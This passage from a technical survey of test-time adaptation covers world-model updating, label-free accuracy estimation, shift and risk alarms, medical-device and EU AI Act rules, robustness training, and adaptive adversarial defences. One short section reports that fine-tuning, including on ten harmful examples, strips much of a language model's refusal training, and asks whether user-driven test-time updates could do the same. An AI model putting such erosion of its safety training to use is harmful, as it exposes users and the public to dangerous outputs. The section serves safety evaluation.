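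AdaJEPA restores the original weights at the start of each new attempt, or episode. Unlike Tent, it can adapt using the observed result of each action, so it does not have to rely on the model's own confidence.

In simulated tests, AdaJEPA nearly doubled the success rate at pushing objects of unfamiliar shapes. It could also make up for a lack of training data. With 1,000 training examples of a single shape, adaptation raised success on that shape from 28.1% to 60.8%, while a frozen model trained on 16 times as much data reached 43.5%. Gains were modest when the object or the target marker changed colour, probably because the model relied on colour to tell them apart. In a maze with altered physics, the frozen model already did well. Its input included the last three frames, so it may have inferred the new conditions from recent motion, much as in rapid motor adaptation.

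The update added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning on an H200, a data-centre processor. This delay was negligible with the slower planner, which took more than three seconds per round. With the fastest combination, the time per round rose by about an eighth, from 0.24 to 0.27 seconds.

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, examined why such small updates help. They reset the simulator to the same state, tried nine actions, and split the prediction errors into an offset b, shared by all actions, and a part d(a) that depends on the action a. If z(a) is the true outcome and g the goal, the planner sees the distance

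‖z(a) + b + d(a) − g‖ = ‖z(a) + d(a) − (g − b)‖

so a shared error has the same effect as moving the goal. Suppose that the goal is 10 cm away and every prediction is 2 cm too far. The planner chooses a push that it expects to move the object 10 cm, and the object stops at 8. Adding only AdaJEPA's shared correction to the frozen model recovered 91% of the improvement in success, and removing that correction from the adapted model eliminated the improvement.

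Part of the offset belongs to a single episode. When the researchers reused the previous episode's correction, success fell below that of the frozen model. Errors that depend on the action recur across episodes, but one episode shows too few actions to correct them. Their own method, sft-JEPA, therefore uses two sets of updates. A fast set changes the predictor's last block and resets after every episode, while a LoRA adapter learns slowly from all past episodes and stays. The table gives success rates with the same type of planner:

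| Method | Familiar shapes | New shapes | New mazes | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 45.2% | 31.3% | 54.0% | 16.7% |
| AdaJEPA, resets every episode | 74.2% | 52.9% | 56.7% | 19.3% |
| JEPA-TTT-EC, never resets | 66.7% | 58.1% | 74.2% | 30.8% |
| sft-JEPA, does both | 83.7% | 70.7% | 74.7% | 41.7% |

The kitchen tasks used a model trained on data from real robots, but all four tests ran in simulation, where failed attempts cause no damage. On a consumer graphics card, sft-JEPA needed less than 100 MB of extra memory and under 0.1 seconds per update. Episodes took no longer than with the frozen model, because the robot reached its goal in fewer rounds of planning.

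The best time to reset depended on how often conditions recurred. Without resets, the fast updates alone lost about 11 points on the pushing tasks. Keeping the updates improved performance in the new mazes, each of which came back about 30 times.

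## Checking a model that keeps changing

A robot can compare its prediction with the next camera image, but an image classifier that adapts with Tent gets no such feedback. Niu and colleagues note that developers have traditionally frozen a model after training and expected it to perform reliably from then on. Tent changes the model's weights after release, so the developer's earlier test results no longer describe the model in use. After an hour of updates, even two copies released on the same day may differ because they received different images.

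Methods that start over with each input largely avoid this problem. LeanTTA's answer depends only on the current image, so a developer can test the whole procedure before release as if it were a fixed model. Methods that carry updates from one input to the next need checks during use.

Label-free accuracy estimation uses unlabelled inputs and the model's outputs to estimate how many predictions are correct. Shift detection tests only whether the inputs or outputs have changed. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives an example from US income data. Washington, DC, and South Dakota differ from California by similar amounts in their average inputs, but the model's error was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota. Rollback restores an earlier saved version of the weights after a bad result.

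### AETTA: disagreement as a stand-in for error

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates a model's accuracy from how often its predictions change when dropout switches off a random part of the network's intermediate outputs. It classifies a batch once normally, then ten more times with dropout.

The idea comes from a result about separately trained networks. Suppose 70% of such networks call an image a cat and 30% call it a dog, and that 70% of images with this split show cats and 30% show dogs. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, which is also the probability that two randomly chosen networks disagree. AETTA assumes that dropout runs behave like separately trained networks and that their vote shares match the true class frequencies.

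A collapsed model breaks the second assumption, because it gives the same wrong answer in every run. AETTA therefore multiplies the disagreement rate D by a correction:

estimated error = D · (E/Eₘₐₓ)⁻³

E is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and all dropout runs, and Eₘₐₓ is the value E takes when that average is spread evenly across the classes. If D is 10%, the estimated error is 10% when E equals Eₘₐₓ and 80% when E is half of Eₘₐₓ.

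Lee and colleagues tested AETTA on a ResNet-18 that adapted to 15 corruptions in turn with six different methods. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test set | Model's average confidence | AETTA | AETTA with the hardest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 15.3 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40.7 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 19.7 | 9.2 | 19.2 |

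AETTA was most useful when adaptation failed. With Tent on CIFAR-100-C, estimating accuracy from average confidence gave an error of 58.3 points, compared with 5.9 for AETTA. But AETTA's estimate was off by 20.2 points with EATA when the model was reset for each CIFAR-100-C corruption.

The correction also raises the estimated error when the predictions cover few classes. A batch containing only zebras would raise the estimate even if the model labelled every zebra correctly. Small batches have a similar effect when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, if a batch of 64 images shows 64 different classes and the model is fully confident, E reaches only 60% of its maximum, and AETTA multiplies any disagreement by 4.6. This may explain some of the larger errors on ImageNet-C. The ten dropout runs also add about ten forward passes per batch, which would cancel much of the time saved by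 a fast adaptation method.

### Accuracy and agreement on the same line

Another approach estimates a network's accuracy on unlabeled target data by comparing several networks. If each network's target accuracy is plotted against its source accuracy, with both transformed by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, the points often lie close to a straight line. The rates at which pairs of networks agree on source and target data, plotted the same way, often follow the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to convert a network's known source accuracy into an estimated target accuracy.

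For some shifts the points are too scattered for this to work. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found that adaptation moves them closer to a line. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, the line explained 33% of the variation in transformed accuracy before adaptation and 97% afterwards.

Their explanation is that adaptation simplifies the shift inside the network. For a linear classifier with two normally distributed classes, accuracy is Φ(m/s), where m is the distance from the class mean to the decision boundary and s is the spread in that direction. If a shift multiplies every such distance by α and every spread by γ, then

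Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, Tent raised the average cosine similarity between source and target class means from 0.69 to 0.99. The shift therefore became mostly a change of scale, and the slope predicted from the features (0.75) was close to the measured slope (0.78). With a slope of 0.75, a network with 95% source accuracy has an estimated target accuracy of 89%.

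The table shows the average estimation error in percentage points for one of the two versions of the method that Kim and colleagues tested:

| Test set | Before adaptation | After Tent |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 13.5 | 2.3 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 2.8 | 3.0 |

A tighter line makes accuracy easier to predict, but the accuracy can still be low. On ImageNet-C images with shot noise, the adapted networks followed the line closely but were about 40 points less accurate than on clean images. The relation was weaker for T3A, which changes only the final classifier, and networks that adapted with very small learning rates did not follow the line.

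The method needs several networks and labelled source data, although 5% of that data worked almost as well as all of it. A developer could meet these requirements more easily on its own hardware than on a phone.

No label-free estimator can be accurate in every case. Jhawar and Wang constructed two cases with the same input distribution, but the frozen model's error is 56.25% in one and 21% in the other. An estimator that uses only inputs and outputs must produce the same estimate for both, so it is wrong by at least 17.6 percentage points in at least one of them. AETTA's assumption about vote shares must also fail in at least one of these cases, and identifying which requires labels.

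### Rollback on an estimated drop

Lee and colleagues used AETTA to decide when to reset a model to its original weights. Their system resets if the last five accuracy estimates are lower than the five before them, or if estimated accuracy falls below a floor such as 20%. They compared it with a system that resets exactly when the corruption changes, which requires information a deployed system would not have. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with adding no resets. The SoTTA method learns from a class-balanced selection of images that the model classifies with high confidence.

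| Method | Reset when the corruption changes | Reset on AETTA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | +38.9 | +36.8 |
| EATA | +22.2 | +48.6 |
| CoTTA | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| SoTTA | +0.7 | −5.0 |
| SAR | −3.3 | −5.7 |
| RoTTA | −7.6 | −6.0 |
| Average | +8.7 | +11.7 |

The higher average comes almost entirely from EATA, which had failed badly. The resets erased useful learning in three methods that were working. Rollback also restores only the weights, so if the hospital has a new scanner, the original model may still do badly on its images.

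### Betting that something has changed

A system that checks for a shift after every input has many chances to raise a false alarm. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, control this risk with an imaginary bet. Before release, the developer records the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out source images. In use, the system does the following for each input:

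1. Calculate u, the share of source images whose predictions had an entropy no higher than the new one. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the imaginary capital, which starts at 1, by 1 + ε(u − 0.5). The stake ε lies between −2 and 2 and depends only on earlier inputs.
3. Adjust ε for the next bet according to which stakes would have won so far.

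If nothing has changed, the average of u is 0.5 and the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely, however long the system runs. If every new prediction has u = 0.8 and the stake is 1, the capital grows by 30% per input and passes 100 after 18 inputs.

The guarantee assumes that the developer knows the source distribution of entropies and that earlier inputs do not help predict the next u. Related video frames violate the second assumption. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a shift that leaves the average of u at 0.5 can go unnoticed.

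An alarm does not mean that the model has become less accurate. The capital reached about 10²⁰⁰ for an unadapted ResNet-50 under the mildest brightness change in ImageNet-C. Bar and colleagues also acknowledge that a change in class frequencies could trigger unnecessary adaptation.

Their method, POEM, uses the same bet to control the updates. It replaces u with

u′ = ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u

and trains the normalisation layers to move the entropy towards the source value at u′. With u = 0.8 and ε = 1, the target is 0.72. With ε = 0 the target equals the current value, so the model barely changes when nothing has shifted. With single images at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, while EATA reached 64.1%. "Protected" describes this restraint, which held up in their tests. The mathematical guarantee covers the alarm and does not promise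 that the adapted model is at least as accurate as the frozen one.

### Alarms for rising error

A more useful alarm would sound only when the error itself exceeds a limit. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) built such an alarm for models that adapt. It sounds when the average error since deployment exceeds the source error by more than a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, after allowing for random variation in both errors.

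With labels, the limit on false alarms requires little more than independent inputs. Without labels, the system counts predictions whose confidence falls below a threshold. Every such prediction is either right or wrong, so

error = uncertain − uncertain but right + confident but wrong

where each term is a share of all inputs. Suppose 40% of predictions in use are uncertain, and 8% of source predictions were uncertain but right. The monitor concludes that the error is at least 32%. This is valid if the share of uncertain but right predictions has not grown by more than the share of confident but wrong ones. Checking that condition requires labels from the new environment.

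The condition can fail and cause a false alarm if the model becomes too cautious, whereas if the model becomes confidently wrong, the bound remains valid but may be too low to trigger an alarm. To reduce missed alarms, Schirmer and colleagues choose a new threshold as the model adapts, using 1,000 labelled source images. Doing this after every batch of 64 would require processing nearly 16 times as many source images as new ones.

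The alarm sounded in fewer than 25 steps for every method tested under severe Gaussian noise, and it also detected a Tent model that had collapsed to predicting one class. For T3A, confidence was a poor signal, and distance to the nearest class prototype worked better. The experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 20%, far more than the 1% in the betting example.

An error rate averaged since deployment can also hide a recent failure. If the error is 10% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 334 batches to exceed 15%, even if the monitor measures every error exactly. An operator can shorten this delay by restarting the average, but each restart uses up some of the allowance for false alarms.

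A few true labels make the assumption about confidence unnecessary. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label most inputs, and true labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the deployed model's error on the unlabelled inputs is 12% when measured against the second model's labels. On the labelled inputs, the same method gives 15%, but the true error is 20%. The method is 5 points too low there, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 5 = 17%. This estimate is right on average however inaccurate the second model is, though an inaccurate model makes the estimate noisier.

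They tested the method on frozen models with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, and allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%:

| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of input | Alarm with labelled inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly noisy photographs | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

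The label-free monitor of Schirmer and colleagues never raised an alarm on the photographs during the test. The unlabelled inputs shortened the delay by 12 to 20%.

Cao proved how long such waits must be when labels are scarce. Suppose a rule requests labels for a share b of inputs under normal conditions and bases these requests only on earlier labels. If the error rises from a safe level to r, above the limit τ, the worst-case delay is at least approximately

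log A / h + 1/b, with h = r log(r/τ) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

The probability of a false alarm within the first m inputs is at most m/A, so a larger A controls false alarms more strictly. With τ = 10%, r = 20% and A = 1,000,000, collecting enough evidence takes about 311 inputs. Waiting for the next label adds 100 inputs if 1% of inputs are labelled, or 1,000 if 0.1% are.

A system can avoid this extra wait by requesting labels as soon as the inputs look different, though a harmless shift can then make it request nearly every label. But if only the correct answers change, the inputs look the same and the full delay applies.

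### Safety training of language models

None of these monitors checks whether a language model still refuses dangerous requests. Developers train models to refuse them, but a test-time update changes weights that those refusals may depend on.

There is little direct evidence on whether test-time adaptation weakens a model's refusals. Hu and colleagues did not test this for TLM, and the results of Akyürek and colleagues on puzzles and language tasks do not answer the question either.

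Even ordinary fine-tuning can make a model comply with more harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a collection of mostly harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples removed most of its refusals.

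These figures do not apply directly to test-time adaptation. Fine-tuning on Alpaca teaches a model to comply with instructions, while TLM trains only on the text of questions. TLM's adapter is small, and fast weights may last only one document. But a system that keeps its updates may train on far more than ten inputs, and users choose those inputs. Developers could measure the effect by giving the model the same harmful requests before adaptation, at intervals during it and after a reset.

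### What US and EU rules allow

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can get permission for some changes in advance. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still need one.

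The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that the manufacturer describe the changes, set out how it will develop, test and install them, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan can cover automatic changes and local ones that differ between sites. But the changes should be specific enough to test, and the manufacturer should not install any change that fails acceptance criteria set in advance.

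The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or a change to the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Article 15(4) also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

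These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that they will apply to high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Medical devices must already comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

### A scanner model that differs at every hospital

Suppose a company sells a breast-cancer detector to 50 hospitals, and the detector adapts its normalisation layers to each hospital's scanner. In the United States, the company could propose this as an automatic, local change. It would have to state which weights can change, by how much, and how it will show that each version is still accurate enough. In the EU, it would have to document the changes and the expected performance before the first assessment.

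A model's performance is harder to demonstrate than its weights are to list. A hospital that finds 50 cancers a year needs two years to collect 100. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a small loss would go unnoticed. All 50 hospitals together find 2,500 cancers a year, but pooling these cases is much more useful for testing one shared model than for testing 50 different ones. Tent changes the weights after every batch, long before anyone could test the previous version.

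A plan would be easier to justify if the detector adapted once to each new scanner, passed a test on labelled local images and then stayed fixed until the equipment changed again. The company would keep the released weights in case it needed to roll back, and record which version processed each scan so that it could trace a missed cancer to a particular update.

Alarms also become harder to manage with 50 versions. If each hospital's monitor has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm and the monitors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%. At the 20% that Schirmer and colleagues allowed, the company should expect up to ten false alarms. A real alarm from a shift detector could mean a new scanner or sicker patients. Radiologists would have to label some scans before the company knew whether to adapt the model, roll it back or do nothing.

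A hospital could also switch on adaptation that the company had not planned for. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. The hospital would then be responsible for the conformity assessment of its own version.

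## Training for robustness in advance, compared with adapting later

A company that sells a cancer detector to 50 hospitals could train one model that works on all their scanners instead of maintaining 50 versions. Developers build this robustness mainly through augmentation, adversarial training, domain generalisation and large-scale pretraining.

### Augmentation and adversarial training

Augmentation alters the training images but keeps their labels. AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2019, sends each image x through three random chains of simple operations, such as rotation and shearing. It then blends the results with the original:

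x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · Σ wᵢcᵢ(x)

Here cᵢ(x) is the output of chain i. The weights wᵢ add up to one, and AugMix draws them and m at random each time. In training, the network processes the original image and two such blends, and adds this term to its usual loss:

λ[H(p̄) − (1/3) Σ H(pⱼ)]

The pⱼ are the three predictions, p̄ is their average and λ sets the strength of the term. The term is zero when all three predictions agree. SHOT's information-maximisation loss has the same form with the opposite sign, because SHOT compares images that should belong to different classes.

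AugMix leaves out operations that closely resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions, so its gains there come from generalising to unfamiliar corruptions. DeepAugment, a later method, runs training images through an image-to-image network with randomly disturbed weights. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* reports that the two together lower ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 53.6%. Tent did about as well with an ordinary ResNet-50, reaching 54.4% in the *MEMO* experiments. AugMix roughly triples the compute needed for training, because the network processes three images instead of one, but it adds no compute at prediction time.

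Adversarial training prepares a model for deliberate attacks. An attacker may add a small change δ to an image, too small for a person to notice, that makes the model give a wrong answer. The developer therefore minimises the loss under the worst allowed change:

minimise over θ: average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

On CIFAR-10, researchers often let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Finding a damaging δ takes several gradient steps for every training image. With ten steps, each update takes about 11 pairs of forward and backward passes instead of one.

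Retraining only the part that needs protection can also be impractical. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion weights and a frozen image encoder. Adversarially training the encoder would require retraining the entire model.

### Domain generalisation

Domain generalisation trains a model on labelled data from several environments, such as several hospitals, to prepare it for one it has never seen. As Xiao and Snoek describe, many methods try to learn features that behave the same way in all the training environments. Others generate additional environments, or train the model on simulated shifts between the existing ones.

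*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), the best-known test of these methods, found little benefit from them. It compared eight methods with plain training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data, using seven datasets, three ways of choosing settings and 45,900 trained networks. No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the three ways of choosing settings. When settings were chosen on held-out data from the training environments, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy in the unseen environment. The best alternative, CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, averaged 67.2%.

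Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's plain training also beat earlier published results from specialised methods. On Office-Home it reached 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method. They suspect that the improvement came from a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning.

Choosing settings was as difficult here as it is for Tent. On Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the relation between image and label changes between environments, invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2% and plain training 58.5% when the researchers used test labels to choose the settings. Without test labels, the two scored 51.8% and 52.0% respectively.

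These results are dated, since they predate today's large pretrained models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz saw promise in methods that adapt at test time. They also remarked that someone who wants to classify cartoons would find it easiest to label a few.

### Large-scale pretraining

Since then, the largest gains in robustness have come from training on far more data. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large image encoders whose weights stay frozen while a linear classifier learns the ImageNet classes from their features. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and the other three from images with captions. The ImageNet-C column gives an error, so lower is better, and the other columns give accuracy:

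| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6% | 91.1% | 86.9% | 71.3% | 79.0% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7% | 92.2% | 89.0% | 71.9% | 80.2% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1% | 81.1% | 81.7% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0% | 92.2% | 84.6% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% | 64.0% | 71.9% |

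ObjectNet contains deliberately difficult photographs of objects. The ImageNet-C figure is probably the mean corruption error, on which an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7%. If so, DINOv3 makes about a quarter as many errors as the ResNet-50 without adaptation.

Size alone does not explain these scores. EVA-CLIP has 18 billion weights and the highest error on ImageNet-C, while the much smaller DINOv2 has one of the lowest. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) likewise found that the robustness of vision-language models does not depend simply on size, and that each family of models has its own weaknesses. More severe damage did not always make the task harder for these models either.

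Training on captions may be part of the reason. According to *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), a model trained to match images with text captures mainly meaning and retains less of the fine visual structure that helps with damaged images. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, compares an image with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. It can therefore classify images into any list of named classes without further training, but its accuracy falls sharply as corruption becomes more severe.

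### The case for adapting

The argument for adaptation rests on three premises:

1. Developers cannot foresee every shift.
2. The inputs a deployed model receives carry information about the shift.
3. A system can use that information cheaply and safely.

Sreeram and colleagues argue that developers cannot foresee every shift because there are too many possible combinations. ImageNet-C has 75 kinds of corruption, counting each severity separately, and combining two different corruptions in one image gives 2,625 more. A supporter of static design can reply that developers need not foresee each kind. AugMix helps with corruptions it never imitates, and DINOv3 was not given a list of them. But even broad training has limits. Models that had scored alike on familiar corruptions differed widely on the artificial distortions of *LAION-C*. Some shifts also come from things that did not exist when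 the model was trained, such as a new scanner. Sreeram and colleagues accept that developers of safety-critical systems may train for the shifts they expect, and see adaptation as a response to the rest. Developers therefore cannot foresee every shift, but this matters less as training covers more of them.

Inputs also carry information, but it may be ambiguous, as with the hospital's new scanner and its sicker patients. An advocate of adaptation can point to cases where outside knowledge rules out one explanation. If a camera's lens fogs up while the mix of animals in front of it stays the same, updating the normalisation statistics is a sensible correction. A frozen model that classifies each image separately does not use this evidence.

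The claim about resource use and safety is the weakest. Tent can do worse than the frozen model on long or fast streams. More cautious alternatives include NEO, recomputed normalisation statistics and regular resets, but NEO loses most of Tent's gain on a ResNet-50, and recomputed statistics still fail when a batch contains only one class. A method can use few resources, be safe under most conditions or be very effective, but the evidence so far doesn't show one that does all three on every kind of stream.

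### The case for a fixed model

Supporters of a fixed model also assume that broad training handles most shifts users meet, that tests run before release remain informative, and that the developer has to make the model robust only once.

The benchmark scores of large encoders support the claim about broad training, but they are averages over public test sets, and images from a hospital's new scanner may resemble none of the training images. The company could collect labelled scans from more hospitals, which would improve every copy of the model. That works for foreseeable differences between scanners, but not for a device that reaches the market next year.

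Test results from before release can also become outdated even if the model stays the same. A ResNet-50 that passed its test may become much less accurate in fog or noise. But if the weights are fixed, the drop must come from the inputs. The developer can retest the same model on new labelled images and combine results from all sites, which is much harder when every site has its own version. This is the best argument for a fixed model where mistakes have serious consequences.

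How often a fixed model needs retraining depends on how fast conditions change. If they change every month, the model needs frequent retraining and is outdated between updates. Scheduled updates still allow a test before each release, whereas Tent changes the model after every batch. The fixed model therefore has the advantage if conditions last longer than it takes to collect data, retrain and test. If they change sooner, adaptation may be the better choice.

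### Whether adaptation still helps strong models

The gains from better training and adaptation would add up if the two corrected different errors, and early results suggested that they partly did. In the 2020 work on recomputed statistics, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues lowered the mean corruption error of the ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment from 53.6% to 45.4%. The ordinary ResNet-50 improved more but still had a much higher error, and the models pretrained on Instagram images did not benefit.

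In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues then updated the weights of a very large network trained with 300 million additional images. This lowered its error from 28.3% to 22.0%, a record in 2021. If DINOv3's figure uses the same measure, that model now does better with its weights frozen.

Recent tests on vision-language models show smaller and less consistent gains. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 adaptation methods under the same conditions. One of the earliest, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), makes 64 versions of an image, keeps those with confident predictions, and minimises the entropy of their average prediction. TPT resembles MEMO but changes only the vectors that represent the words "a photo of a".

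The table shows average accuracy. The detailed tests cover ten sets of categories such as car models and flowers, and the natural shifts are ImageNet-v2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and sketches. CoOp adjusts CLIP's prompt with labelled images before release. SigLIP is a newer model similar to CLIP, and the tests on it include only methods that adapt to each image separately:

| Model | Test | Frozen | TPT | Best method |
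|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Detailed categories | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.4% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Natural shifts | 40.7% | 43.8% | 44.9% |
| CLIP with CoOp | Detailed categories | 56.2% | 57.1% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP, ViT-Base | Detailed categories | 73.9% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| SigLIP, ViT-Base | Natural shifts | 67.3% | 68.2% | 72.4% |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that newer methods improve little on TPT, combine poorly with tuning before release, and often make a model less trustworthy, for example by making its confidence less reliable. The table partly supports these conclusions. Tuning with CoOp before release halved TPT's gain, but the best method gained almost as much with CoOp as without it.

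ZERO, the best method for SigLIP, raised its accuracy on natural shifts by an average of 5 points. It changes no weights and takes a majority vote among the model's confident predictions on different versions of an image. Almost all of the gain came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 61.8%. Accuracy rose by only 2.5 points on ImageNet-v2 and 1.2 on ImageNet-R, and did not improve on sketches.

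Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, tested more than 20 methods on a CLIP model with a ViT-Base encoder. On the same four natural shifts, accuracy rose from 57.2% to at most 63.0%. SigLIP, whose encoder has the same architecture, reaches 67.3% when frozen, so choosing a better pretrained model helps more on these shifts than any method tested. On ImageNet-C, the best method raised CLIP's accuracy from 25.5% to 30.9%, compared with 55.5% for the frozen ViT-Base from earlier sections, which learned the ImageNet classes from labels. CLIP, however, needs no such training for a new list of classes.

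Huang and colleagues also found that raising the number of TPT's gradient steps from 1 to 20 added about 4 points but took 15 times as long. Using more versions of each image added almost as much with a single step, and keeping only the versions on which the model was confident added another 3 points. The information extracted from the image therefore mattered at least as much as the optimisation. No type of method was best for every shift, and two methods fell below 5% on ImageNet-C.

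Adaptation can still help when a model has a larger encoder. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 50.4% on ImageNet-C with the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, ahead of all the competing methods it tested. It also found that better class descriptions helped, but that adaptation could still improve the results. Models that write about images can benefit too. In *ClipTTT* (2026), test-time training led a model to mention fewer objects that were not in the picture, even for undamaged images.

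These results may not hold for other kinds of data. Lee and colleagues tested four large pretrained models for electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Adapting the models with Tent or SHOT generally reduced accuracy, even on new patients from datasets that the models had seen in pretraining.

The hardest test used electrodes in the ear instead of on the scalp to identify stages of sleep. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, which gives every sleep stage the same weight, in percentage points:

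| Pretrained model | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | −6.4 | −6.5 | +4.8 |
| REVE-Base | −3.2 | −1.8 | +3.7 |
| REVE-Large | −1.8 | −6.8 | +2.2 |
| TFM-Tokenizer | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

T3A's largest average gain was 18.9 points, for REVE-Base on seizure detection, but it reduced accuracy in classifying recordings as normal or abnormal. Larger batches didn't consistently help any of the methods. Lee and colleagues tested only three general methods and none designed for EEG, so a specialised method might do better. They suspect that gradient updates damage what the models learned in pretraining, but did not test this.

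### Deliberate attacks

Some defences against deliberate attacks are meant to work by adapting at test time, so that an attacker who studied the released model faces a different one. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine such defences. Some repaired the image before classification, and others changed the model or its features. In these tests, the attacker knew both the model's weights and the defence.

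The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for five of the nine. The last column is the same model without the defence:

| What the defence does | Time per prediction, static = 1 | Originally reported | Re-tested | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 2 | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Repairs the image with a hand-designed objective | 8 | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
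| Repairs the image with up to 40 gradient steps | 407 | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Repairs the image with a generative model | 176 | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Repairs the image with a label-free task | 518 | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

None of the nine adaptive defences clearly improved on the best static ones, and four made an already robust model less robust. The generative model protected a classifier that had no other defence, but adversarial training gives much better protection and adds no time per prediction.

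The original tests overestimated the defences because the attacks were too weak. An attacker normally follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and a defence that runs its own optimisation can obscure that gradient without making the model safer. In the test of the differential-equation layer, the attack software also returned the unaltered image whenever it failed to fool the static model. Most of the images used to attack the defended model were therefore unaltered, and accuracy appeared to be 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues instead used the most harmful altered images the software could produce, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

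*T-VSS* (2026), a later defence of this kind, corrects the features of CLIP models during use. On an adversarially trained CLIP encoder, it raised accuracy under attack by 9.7 points, to 22.0%. This was only 0.8 points more than R-TPT, an earlier adaptive method. The result suggests that adversarial training and correction during use can be combined, although the model still gets most attacked images wrong. Given the 2022 results, the main question is whether such gains survive an attack designed against the correction.

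A defence against attacks may fail under ordinary shifts. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, one such defence, R-TPT, reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.5% to 4.5%.

### What each approach costs over its lifetime

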